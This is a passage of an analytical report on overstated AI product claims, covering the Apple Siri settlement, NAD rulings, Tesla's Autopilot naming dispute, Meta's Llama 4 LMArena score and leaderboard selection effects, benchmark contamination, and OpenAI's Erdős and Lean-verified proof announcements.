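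Such a low rate would be normal, or even a little high. The buyers' lawyers told the court about four earlier settlements over consumer devices. In three of them, between 2.6% and 3.6% of eligible people made a claim, and in the fourth, over faulty Nexus phones, 18% did. If buyers claim for 3.6% of the iPhones, each payment will reach the $95 cap and about $47 million will be left over. None of it can go back to Apple. The two sides would have to find a practical way to distribute it to buyers or agree on an outside recipient, with the court's approval.

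The $61.06 is also the lawyers' estimate of how much each buyer overpaid. Their survey expert used a method called conjoint analysis, asking consumers to choose between hypothetical phones with different features and prices to estimate how much more they would pay for a given feature. The expert concluded that the new Siri added 5.5% to the price of a phone, or about $61 on an average price of about $1,110. That comes to $2.26 billion for all the phones together, and the settlement is about 11% of that total.

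Apple will pay back $250 million of the estimated $2.26 billion it gained from the advertising. If that estimate is right, the payment is too little to deter such claims, as it was in the Air AI case.

There are good reasons to think the estimate is too high, though. The buyers' lawyers hired the expert, and people choosing between imaginary phones may care more about a listed feature than they would in a shop. The survey also compared a phone with the new Siri to a phone that would never get it, but Apple had promised to deliver it later. Apple argued that buyers would have no damages once it delivered the new Siri. It relied on a 2013 case in which a court refused to let Hewlett-Packard customers sue as a group because a software update had given them what they paid for.

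No court ruled on that argument in the Siri case, and it goes too far. Suppose a buyer keeps a phone for four years and waits two of them for the new Siri. She has missed half of the use of it that she paid for, a loss of about $30 on the expert's figures. Across all the phones, that would total about $1.1 billion, still more than four times the settlement.

Apple also argued that it had always told customers the features would come over time, that it had delivered more than 20 other AI features, and that people buy new iPhones for many reasons. The last point is surely true, but the survey was designed to separate the value of Siri from those other reasons. The buyers also cited research by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, in which people thinking of buying a new iPhone were more interested in the upgraded Siri than in any other Apple Intelligence feature.

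By November 2026, Apple had released the new Siri in its latest software. It was also testing a daily limit on free use of the features that run on its servers, along with paid upgrades, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). A tight limit would weaken Apple's argument that late delivery makes up for the wait, because it had told the buyers' lawyers that it expected to provide the features at no extra cost.

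The settlement does not affect two other suits in which Apple shareholders seek compensation over the Siri delays. One of those suits is on the company's behalf. South Korea's regulator is also reviewing how Apple advertised AI on the iPhone 16.

### Edited demonstrations and satisfied users

The National Advertising Division's cases on several other AI products cover ways of overstating an ability that are unrelated to release dates. Mon describes a number of these cases in *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*.

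To make its December 2023 launch video for Gemini, Google's staff gave the model still images and typed prompts, then shortened its answers and cut the waiting time. The video appeared to show Gemini watching live video, listening to a person and answering at once. It carried a brief on-screen notice, "sequences shortened throughout", which the National Advertising Division thought was not enough.

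A careful viewer might have guessed from the notice about the cuts that the real model was slower, but could not have worked out that it had been given photographs. Following a moving scene is a different ability from describing a still picture. Google responded by unlisting the video, which removed it from search results.

Microsoft advertised Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, as working "seamlessly" across a user's data. The division found that this was true of many tasks, but that one part of the product, Business Chat, needed extra manual steps to match what Copilot could do inside a particular Office program. It recommended that Microsoft disclose the limits that would matter to a buyer, but did not ask it to list every limitation.

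Microsoft had also advertised that roughly seven in ten users said Copilot made them more productive. The division accepted that the user survey behind this claim showed what users believed, but found that it did not support the message that they had become more productive. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis.

People can easily feel more productive with a tool when they aren't. Suppose a report used to take an employee 30 minutes to write. Copilot now drafts it in two minutes, and she spends another 35 correcting it. She may well feel faster, because correcting a draft is less tiring than starting from an empty page, but the report has taken seven minutes longer. To support a claim about productivity, a company would have to compare the time and quality of work done with and without the tool, preferably by randomly assigning who uses it. That costs more than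 a questionnaire and may produce a less favorable result.

The maker of a smart refrigerator advertised that AI "automatically recognizes" the food inside so that owners "always know" what they have. The system recognised 37 foods, and only if they were in the main compartment and either unpackaged or in clear containers. The maker agreed to stop making the claims. In another case, a company advertised that its baby monitor's alerts would help keep children safe. The division found that the company had tested the alerts on small samples without documenting its methods, and recommended that it drop the safety language.

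### Tesla's names in California

A misleading product name is harder to correct than a web page, because customers, journalists and even critics repeat it whenever they mention the product. Tesla introduced the name "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016. Both refer to systems that can steer, brake and accelerate while a driver supervises.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state. According to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla's marketing from May 2021 used both names. Tesla also stated that the system was "designed to be able to" make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat." The first phrase describes the engineers' goal, but a hurried reader could easily take it as a description of the car. The cars could not drive themselves at the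 time, and in February 2026 the DMV maintained that they still couldn't.

The DMV filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences in November 2023. Tesla then changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" but kept "Autopilot". An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025.

Tesla argued that the DMV had in effect approved both names, because it had known about them since the company introduced them and had never objected. Tesla also argued that the accusations violated its right to free speech, and it pointed to warnings on its website that the features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous.

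The judge rejected these arguments in November 2025, reasoning that a reasonable buyer would probably expect a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" to travel safely without a driver's constant attention. That expectation was wrong, both technically and under traffic law. "Autopilot" was ambiguous, and the judge found that Tesla had used the ambiguity to mislead. An aircraft's autopilot holds a course while trained pilots monitor it, so the name has an accurate meaning. But few car buyers have flown a plane, and many would take the word to mean that the car drives itself.

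The DMV's long silence could not have made Tesla's product names any less misleading to buyers, who knew nothing about what the DMV had or hadn't objected to. Tesla's complaint about the silence still deserves some sympathy, because the company had spent a decade building the brand and the delay meant that more people bought cars under those names. Tesla's website warnings that the car is not autonomous had the same weakness as Apple's footnote. They contradicted the name "Full Self-Driving", and a buyer who had heard the name from friends may never have read them.

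The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, so that part would never take effect, and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". After that, Tesla could lose its right to sell cars in the state for a month. On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

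### Money for buyers or a change of name

Apple buyers who file a claim will get money, nearly three years after the first of them bought their phones. The DMV's case changed how Tesla describes its cars to future customers, but existing buyers get no money from it, even though many of them paid thousands of dollars for Full Self-Driving.

That was probably more urgent for Tesla, because a driver who overestimates Autopilot may stop watching the road, while a person who overestimates Siri is only disappointed. A payment to past buyers would not reduce that risk while the name stayed in use. The threat to the dealer licence was also well chosen, because Tesla could remove it at any time by changing a word, and losing a month of sales in California, its largest US market, would have been expensive.

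The DMV was slow, however, and nearly five years passed between the May 2021 marketing and the compliance announcement. The National Advertising Division, which cannot punish anyone, finished its Apple case about seven months after the iPhone 16 went on sale. Its job was easier because Apple had already admitted that Siri was late and was changing its advertisements anyway.

A regulator has one large advantage over buyers who sue. The DMV had to show that Tesla's marketing was misleading, but not which customers had seen it. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed California customers to sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the customers had not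 proved that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. They can still sue individually, but few will hire a lawyer over a few thousand dollars.

Apple could have raised the same objection. It agreed to treat the buyers as a single group only for the settlement, so they never had to prove what each had seen. The buyers' case might have been stronger than the one against Tesla, because Apple had shown the new Siri in commercials, online videos and its own presentations. Even so, $250 million looks like a better result for iPhone buyers after the Tesla ruling than it did in May.

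The DMV's penalty was probably an even weaker deterrent than Apple's settlement, because Tesla kept everything it had earned while using the two names. A company that expects similar treatment is better off making the claim and withdrawing it when someone objects.

The new name is also an awkward compromise. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" displays its qualification more prominently than Apple's footnote did. But a car that fully drives itself needs no supervisor, so "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving." The name might well fail the National Advertising Division's rule that a disclosure may not contradict the main message, though the DMV accepted it as a clarification.

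## Benchmark scores: Meta's Llama 4

A benchmark score is more precise than a name like "Full Self-Driving", but the company still chooses which version of its model to test. In April 2025 Meta advertised Llama 4's second place on a widely watched chatbot leaderboard. The version tested was not available to the public, and the version that people could download ranked 32nd.

### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

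LMArena is a public website that ranks chatbots by popular vote. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, under the research group LMSYS, and has been named Arena since January 2026. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the voting procedure. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models the site chooses, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then votes for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't sway it.

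Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry system, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The method gives each model a positive strength, π, and assumes that A beats B with probability π_A / (π_A + π_B). Software then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The site reports them on the scale that chess players use for Elo ratings, where a rating R is 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant. In terms of ratings, the formula becomes:

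P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The expected win rate depends only on the gap between two ratings. If A is 100 points ahead, it is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%, of the time. A 10-point lead gives 51% and a 400-point lead 91%. In June 2026 the top models were within about 55 points of each other, according to Local AI Master. The leader would beat a model 55 points below it in only 58% of contests. With ratings that close together, a few points can move a model several places.

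The votes also measure which answers visitors prefer, and those may not be correct. Someone who asks about tax law often can't tell which answer is right and may choose the longer or friendlier one.

### Second place for an unreleased model

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick, for anyone to download. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena." That score put the experimental version just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o.

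Researchers then read the fine print in Meta's own materials, which described the version on LMArena as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta had not released this version, called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

Meta did put the words "experimental chat version" in the same sentence as the score, which is better disclosure than Apple's footnote. But the sentence was about Maverick's value for money, and the announcement invited readers to download Maverick that day. Meta didn't say in that sentence that the model that scored 1417 was unavailable, or how much worse the available one might be. Simon Willison, an independent researcher who documents new models closely, told The Verge that he was kicking himself for missing the small print. He called the score "completely worthless to me", since he couldn't use the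 model that had earned it. If an expert reader missed the qualification, the announcement would probably do badly under the FTC's test for deception.

LMArena responded within days, saying in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that "Meta should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. It published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could read the answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers as long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena also tested the downloadable Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

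LMArena's style control setting estimates how much voters reward length and formatting and removes that effect. With it on, the experimental model fell from second to fifth. That is still far above 32nd, so the experimental model was probably better in other ways too, or voters liked something the setting doesn't measure, such as its chatty tone.

The released Maverick was better than its 32nd place suggests. Score differences were often marginal, and The Decoder points out that even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On an index of seven standard tests by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the released Maverick scored 49, one point behind GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

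### Meta's replies and LeCun's account

A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants." heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. That is a fair defence of the testing, but it doesn't explain why Meta put the result in the launch announcement of a different model.

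Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions, calling it "simply not true". He blamed the models' uneven quality on hosting services that had not yet set them up properly. Technical details did affect some results. Artificial Analysis had been rejecting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, Scout's index score rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50. But hosting problems don't explain why the model on LMArena was different from the one Meta released.

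According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the published numbers were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had picked different models for different tests to get higher scores.

This is a more serious admission than the one about LMArena. Suppose one variant scores 80 in coding and 60 in conversation, and another scores 60 in coding and 80 in conversation. A company that tests each variant only on its strong subject can publish real scores of 80 in both, even though no customer can get a single model that scores 80 in both.

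LeCun had reasons to be harsh, since he was leaving to start his own company and regards language models as a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He also doesn't identify the benchmarks in the quoted remarks. Still, he was a senior insider describing his own employer, and his account fits what LMArena had already established. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

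### Selection among variants

Long before Llama 4, companies could test unreleased models on LMArena under code names. LMSYS (2024) published a policy under which the site kept such a model running until its rating settled or the company withdrew it, then shared the result privately. This helps companies choose between designs, but it also lets them test many variants and publish only the best score, which will be too high even if the variants are equally good.

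Suppose ten variants each have a true rating of 1300. Their measured ratings will differ from this by random amounts because the votes are only a sample. If the standard deviation of that error (its typical size) is 10 points, each variant has about a 16% chance of scoring above 1310, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%. On average, the best of the ten scores 1.54 standard deviations above the true rating, or about 1315. The company can publish that score without inventing any votes. If LMArena then collected a new set of votes on the same variant, the rating from those votes would average 1300.

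The boost from luck grows slowly with the number of variants. The best of two scores is 0.56 standard deviations too high on average, the best of 27 about 2.0, and the best of 50 about 2.25. Quadrupling the number of votes halves the error and therefore the boost. The rating formula implies a typical error of roughly 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents, if ties are ignored. After 3,000 votes that is about 6 points, so luck would add about 10 points to the best of ten variants and 13 to the best of 27.

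Real variants, however, differ in quality. Suppose their true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, while the error stays at 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the best of ten scores about 34 points above average. On average, four-fifths of that lead (400/500) is real, meaning that LMArena's voters would prefer the same variant again. Customers get the real part of the lead if the company releases the winning variant. Meta published one version's score and released another, so its customers did not get it.

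### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how common private testing was. Several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on LMArena, and they started the study after one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. They assembled records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 random contests from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models.

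The researchers found that Meta had 27 private variants shortly before the Llama 4 launch and that Google had 10. The start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. Cohere had four, which the researchers had submitted for their own experiments.

The paper's most disputed result comes from a simulation of how much a company gains by picking the best of many variants. The paper reports this gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in its summary of findings and about 50 points for twenty in the main text. By the arithmetic above, the ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second.

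*Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, objects that the result depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose, and that it mixes luck with real differences between variants. Both objections are fair. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical models and real voting data, and reports a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. The rough formula above gives 14 points, which ties would lower slightly. With an 11-point advantage, a model wins 51.6% of contests that would otherwise be even.

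Singh and colleagues also ran a live experiment. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B to LMArena without saying that they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two slightly different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but it supports the researchers' argument that a company can gain from noise. The intervals were about 21 points either way, so two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average. A company could move up several places by entering the same model twice and keeping the better score. The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to attribute to chance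 because it is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably preferred one version.

LMArena therefore has the stronger case about luck. But companies also learn what voters like, and that may matter more. The researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with LMArena conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested each version against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with another AI model as the judge. The win rate was 23.5% with no LMArena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, did not improve with the added data. They were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

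The paper's abstract describes this as a gain of "up to 112%", which sounds enormous, though the model only matched an older one. LMArena also reasonably objects that no human voted in the experiment. The experiment is still good evidence that a company can make its model better at pleasing LMArena's users without making it more knowledgeable.

LMArena defended private testing by saying that any provider could use it and that a benchmark should help companies find their best model. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also publishes scores only for models that the public can use. Willison was disappointed that an early version of this reply skipped the point that interested him most. If companies can test dozens of variants and hide the losing scores, they have a strong incentive to tune for the leaderboard,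 and readers can't see how many variants a company tried to get its score. LMArena also has a financial interest here, because it sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

### How LMArena changed its rules

In May 2025 LMArena (2025) adopted a policy for companies that test more than ten models in parallel before a release. The site would mark the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. This is a sensible way to correct for luck, because the fresh votes play no part in the selection. LMArena also promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could recompute the ratings.

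The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address what Meta did more directly. A company that wants a score on the leaderboard before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, the site removes the model until it can retest it. Any score that relies on pre-release votes now counts as preliminary, however many variants the company tried.

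Companies may still test several variants, and the lower scores stay private. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Publishing the number of variants would be an easy compromise, since a reader who knows that a score is the best of 27 can discount it.

### Other choices that raise a score

Companies also choose which rival models to include in their comparisons. In its announcement, Meta compared Maverick with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Scout with three other small models. Meta did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one model above Maverick on LMArena, anywhere in the text. It called both models the best "in its class", but it had defined the classes. Comparing models of similar size or price is often reasonable, because it helps buyers with a fixed budget, but it becomes misleading when the class excludes whichever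 rival would win. The model card's tables, as reproduced in *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the public documents, compare the new models only with Meta's older ones.

The choice of test can have a larger effect. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and cited tests in which the model had to find a small piece of information hidden in a very long text. The website Fiction.live tests whether models can follow a complicated story, including which character knows what. At 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6% right, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Scout may well accept 10 million tokens and find a sentence among them, but a lawyer who wants it to understand a long contract needs it to follow a complicated text.

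A company can also raise a model's score by giving it more attempts at each question. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. If the company runs it 64 times and submits the most common answer, it will be right about 99% of the time. A chart that showed this result beside a rival's single attempt could make two identical models look very different. Meta's model card avoids this by labelling its coding results "pass@1", which means one attempt per problem.

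More computing per attempt has a similar effect. Many models have an effort setting that controls how long they work on an answer. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* listed "Gemini 4 Carbon (High)" as the top entry on the text leaderboard in late October 2026. The label is accurate, but a customer who picks a cheaper setting shouldn't expect the same quality.

Charts can exaggerate small differences. If a bar chart of LMArena ratings started at 1,040, one of two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B would have a bar more than twice as tall as the other's. Starting the axis at zero would not help much, because the ratings have no natural zero and adding 500 to all of them would change nothing. It is better to convert the gap into a win rate. The higher-rated copy would be expected to beat the other 52% of the time.

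### Test questions in the training data

SWE-bench Verified, one of the most quoted programming benchmarks, has become less reliable because of contamination, the leak of test questions into training data. The benchmark tests whether a model can fix real bugs in public software projects, and a fix counts if it passes the project's own tests. By early 2026 the best systems were scoring near 80%.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) summarises the audit behind this decision. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Tests that reject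 correct solutions lower a model's score, while memorised solutions can raise it. Because the audit covered only problems that the model had struggled with, the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower.

Leading models scored only about 23% on a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out. Its designers used private code that the models were unlikely to have seen. They also made the problems longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from models being unable to rely on memorised answers. The audit shows that one benchmark had become a poor measure, but a model can memorise some answers and still be a good programmer. Landgrebe and Smith use the audit to support their view that human-like general intelligence is mathematically impossible for machines, which goes far beyond what it shows.

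One way to detect contamination is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. A capable model could work out the right answer, but it would be unlikely to guess the exact wording of a wrong one unless it had seen the question. Some commercial models reproduced the hidden options, which suggests they had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that works reliably for every kind of contamination.

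Preventing contamination is easier, because developers can test models on problems newer than their training data. Meta tested Llama 4's programming on problems dated between October 2024 and February 2025, after the models' stated knowledge cutoff of August 2024. Unless later stages of training used newer material, the models can't have seen those problems. Maverick's 43.4% on them is therefore more trustworthy than its 69.8% on a set of science questions that had been public for longer. But even LMArena's live prompts can repeat, and Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

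Al-Dahle's denial that Meta trained on test questions is hard to check. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta a score of zero for identifying its largest public sources of training data. Even if the denial is sincere, test questions could have entered the training data by accident.

### Why downloadable weights made the case easy to catch

Meta had released Llama 4's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so within days people could run Maverick themselves and compare its answers with those on LMArena. Several testers noticed that the downloaded version performed differently, even with Meta's recommended instructions. LMArena could add that version to the leaderboard and measure the difference. Other people could repeat the comparison because a downloaded file doesn't change.

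A closed model is harder to check because it runs on the company's own computers and the company can change it without notice. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard matched the one customers could pay for. If customers complained that a closed model seemed worse than its ranking, the company could blame an update or a busy server, and the customers would have no fixed copy for comparison. LMArena's demand for written confirmation helps because a false statement is harder to explain away than a vague phrase in a launch post, but someone still has to discover that the statement is false.

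Outsiders couldn't tell from Llama 4's weights what Meta had trained it on, or how Meta's other private variants had scored. They have even less to work with for Meta's next model, Muse Spark, which *Life After Llama* describes as a closed alternative to the company's earlier open-weights strategy.

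## Research announcements: OpenAI and the Erdős problems

Outsiders caught Meta because they could run Llama 4 themselves. A company that announces a mathematical discovery often keeps the model private, but it can publish the proof, which experts can check without the model. Such an announcement also implies that nobody had solved the problem before. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive credited GPT-5 with solving ten problems that already had published solutions.

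### How "listed as open" became "unsolved"

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. It covered 1,103 problems at the time, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*. Bloom marks a problem "open" when he doesn't know of a paper that solves it, so an "open" problem may already have a solution.

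eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) gives the posts in order. On 12 October, Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". It had "solved" problem 339, he joked, by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems "listed as open", as well as substantial progress towards solving another eleven. OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, retold this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that they had all been open for decades.

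To "find" a solution can mean to locate it or to work it out. Sellke's phrase "listed as open" allows either meaning, since a problem on Bloom's list may already have a published solution. Weil instead called the problems "previously unsolved." An unsolved problem has no solution to locate, so readers could only conclude that GPT-5 had produced ten new proofs. The Decoder also faults Bubeck for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" when he knew what GPT-5 had contributed.

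Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about. (The Decoder quotes him as saying "misinterpretation", which is milder, so even the correction changed in retelling.) Weil deleted the post and said that he had misunderstood Sellke's. OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

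Weil's explanation is plausible, because a deliberate lie about a public list of problems would have been easy to expose. He could have avoided the mistake by linking to the ten papers, since their dates show they are older than GPT-5. The post drew ridicule, including from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called the episode "embarrassing". The FTC's deception test would fit the post poorly, because few people choose a chatbot for its record on Erdős problems, though an investor might care.

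Even so, Bloom called GPT-5's literature search "already useful and impressive enough", and it had found papers that he had missed. GPT-5 was good at finding relevant papers scattered across fields that use different terms for the same thing, where keyword searches work poorly. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought that AI would be most immediately useful in mathematics for speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, with experts checking the output.

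### New proofs in 2026

Within months, AI systems were doing much more than searching. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their current research, so a model could not simply look up the answers. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI claimed to have solved six of them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that experts judged about five correct after review.

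In May an internal OpenAI model disproved an important conjecture by Erdős. He had proposed in 1946 that the number of pairs among *n* points on a plane that are exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model disproved this with a construction from algebraic number theory, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Weil had announced this kind of achievement seven months earlier, before it had happened.

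On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems. Later that month it announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

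Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two similar calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly. The conjecture is that no comparably efficient method exists for the permanent.

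*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports two lower bounds on the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute an *n* × *n* permanent. Anthropic proved a bound of about exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)), where *c* is a positive constant. This equals *n* raised to the power *c*(log *n*)^(1/3), which keeps growing with *n*, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, far more than either bound, so the minimum number needed is still unknown.

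### What Lean checks

Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes the definitions, the theorem statement and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. This check is especially valuable for proofs too long for a human referee. Aaronson (2026) says in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean proof of the hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines.

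Lean checks the proof of whatever statement the author typed, which may differ from the theorem in the press release. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. An author might write the theorem for all "natural numbers", forgetting that these include zero in Lean. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean will accept it as a well-formed statement but reject any attempt to prove it.

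A statement that is too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem adds the condition that *a*, *b* and *c* are all odd. Then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is even and *cⁿ* is odd, so they can never be equal. The proof takes one line and is valid, but a company that announced it as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be making a false claim.

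A reader therefore needs to compare the main statement in the Lean file with the theorem in the paper, and then check the definitions behind it. Many definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library that human experts have checked, but new research often requires new ones. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra with a famously long proof, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The blogger behind Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully.

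The next step is to compile the code, which can require an expensive computer. Anthropic asked the same blogger to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean can also list the axioms that a proof uses. An author may declare anything an axiom, including the theorem itself, and the code will still compile, so this list needs to be checked. Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that could have let it accept an invalid proof. Rechecking the proof with a separately written kernel reduces that risk.

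These checks found gaps in OpenAI's October release. By Xena's count, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the file covered the full conjecture, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" beside the title could easily have assumed so, much as readers of Apple's web page assumed that "Available Now" covered Siri.

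About half of the 722 manuscripts were unverified at release, according to Liu. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. None of the three had Lean code, so the error shows the risk of releasing unchecked papers rather than a failure of Lean.

### The Yang–Mills committee

Five outside experts, led by the physicist David Gross, reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reviewers spent much of their time on the definitions. A computer had settled whether the formal proof was valid, but the harder question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced."

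The Lean theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. OpenAI was right about its result, but its original theorem did not fully support the announcement. The result is only half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The other half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

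The committee drew criticism for withholding OpenAI's files while it checked them, since nobody else could examine the proof. On 25 November it released all the remaining material and marked each item as unassessed. It still favoured a short check before publication, but thought physicists as a whole should set the policy.

### Novelty and credit to earlier work

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on. Lean can't detect this because it only checks whether the proof is valid. Missing credit is unfair to the earlier researchers, and it also distorts the capability claim, because readers who don't know about the earlier work will attribute all of the ideas to the model.

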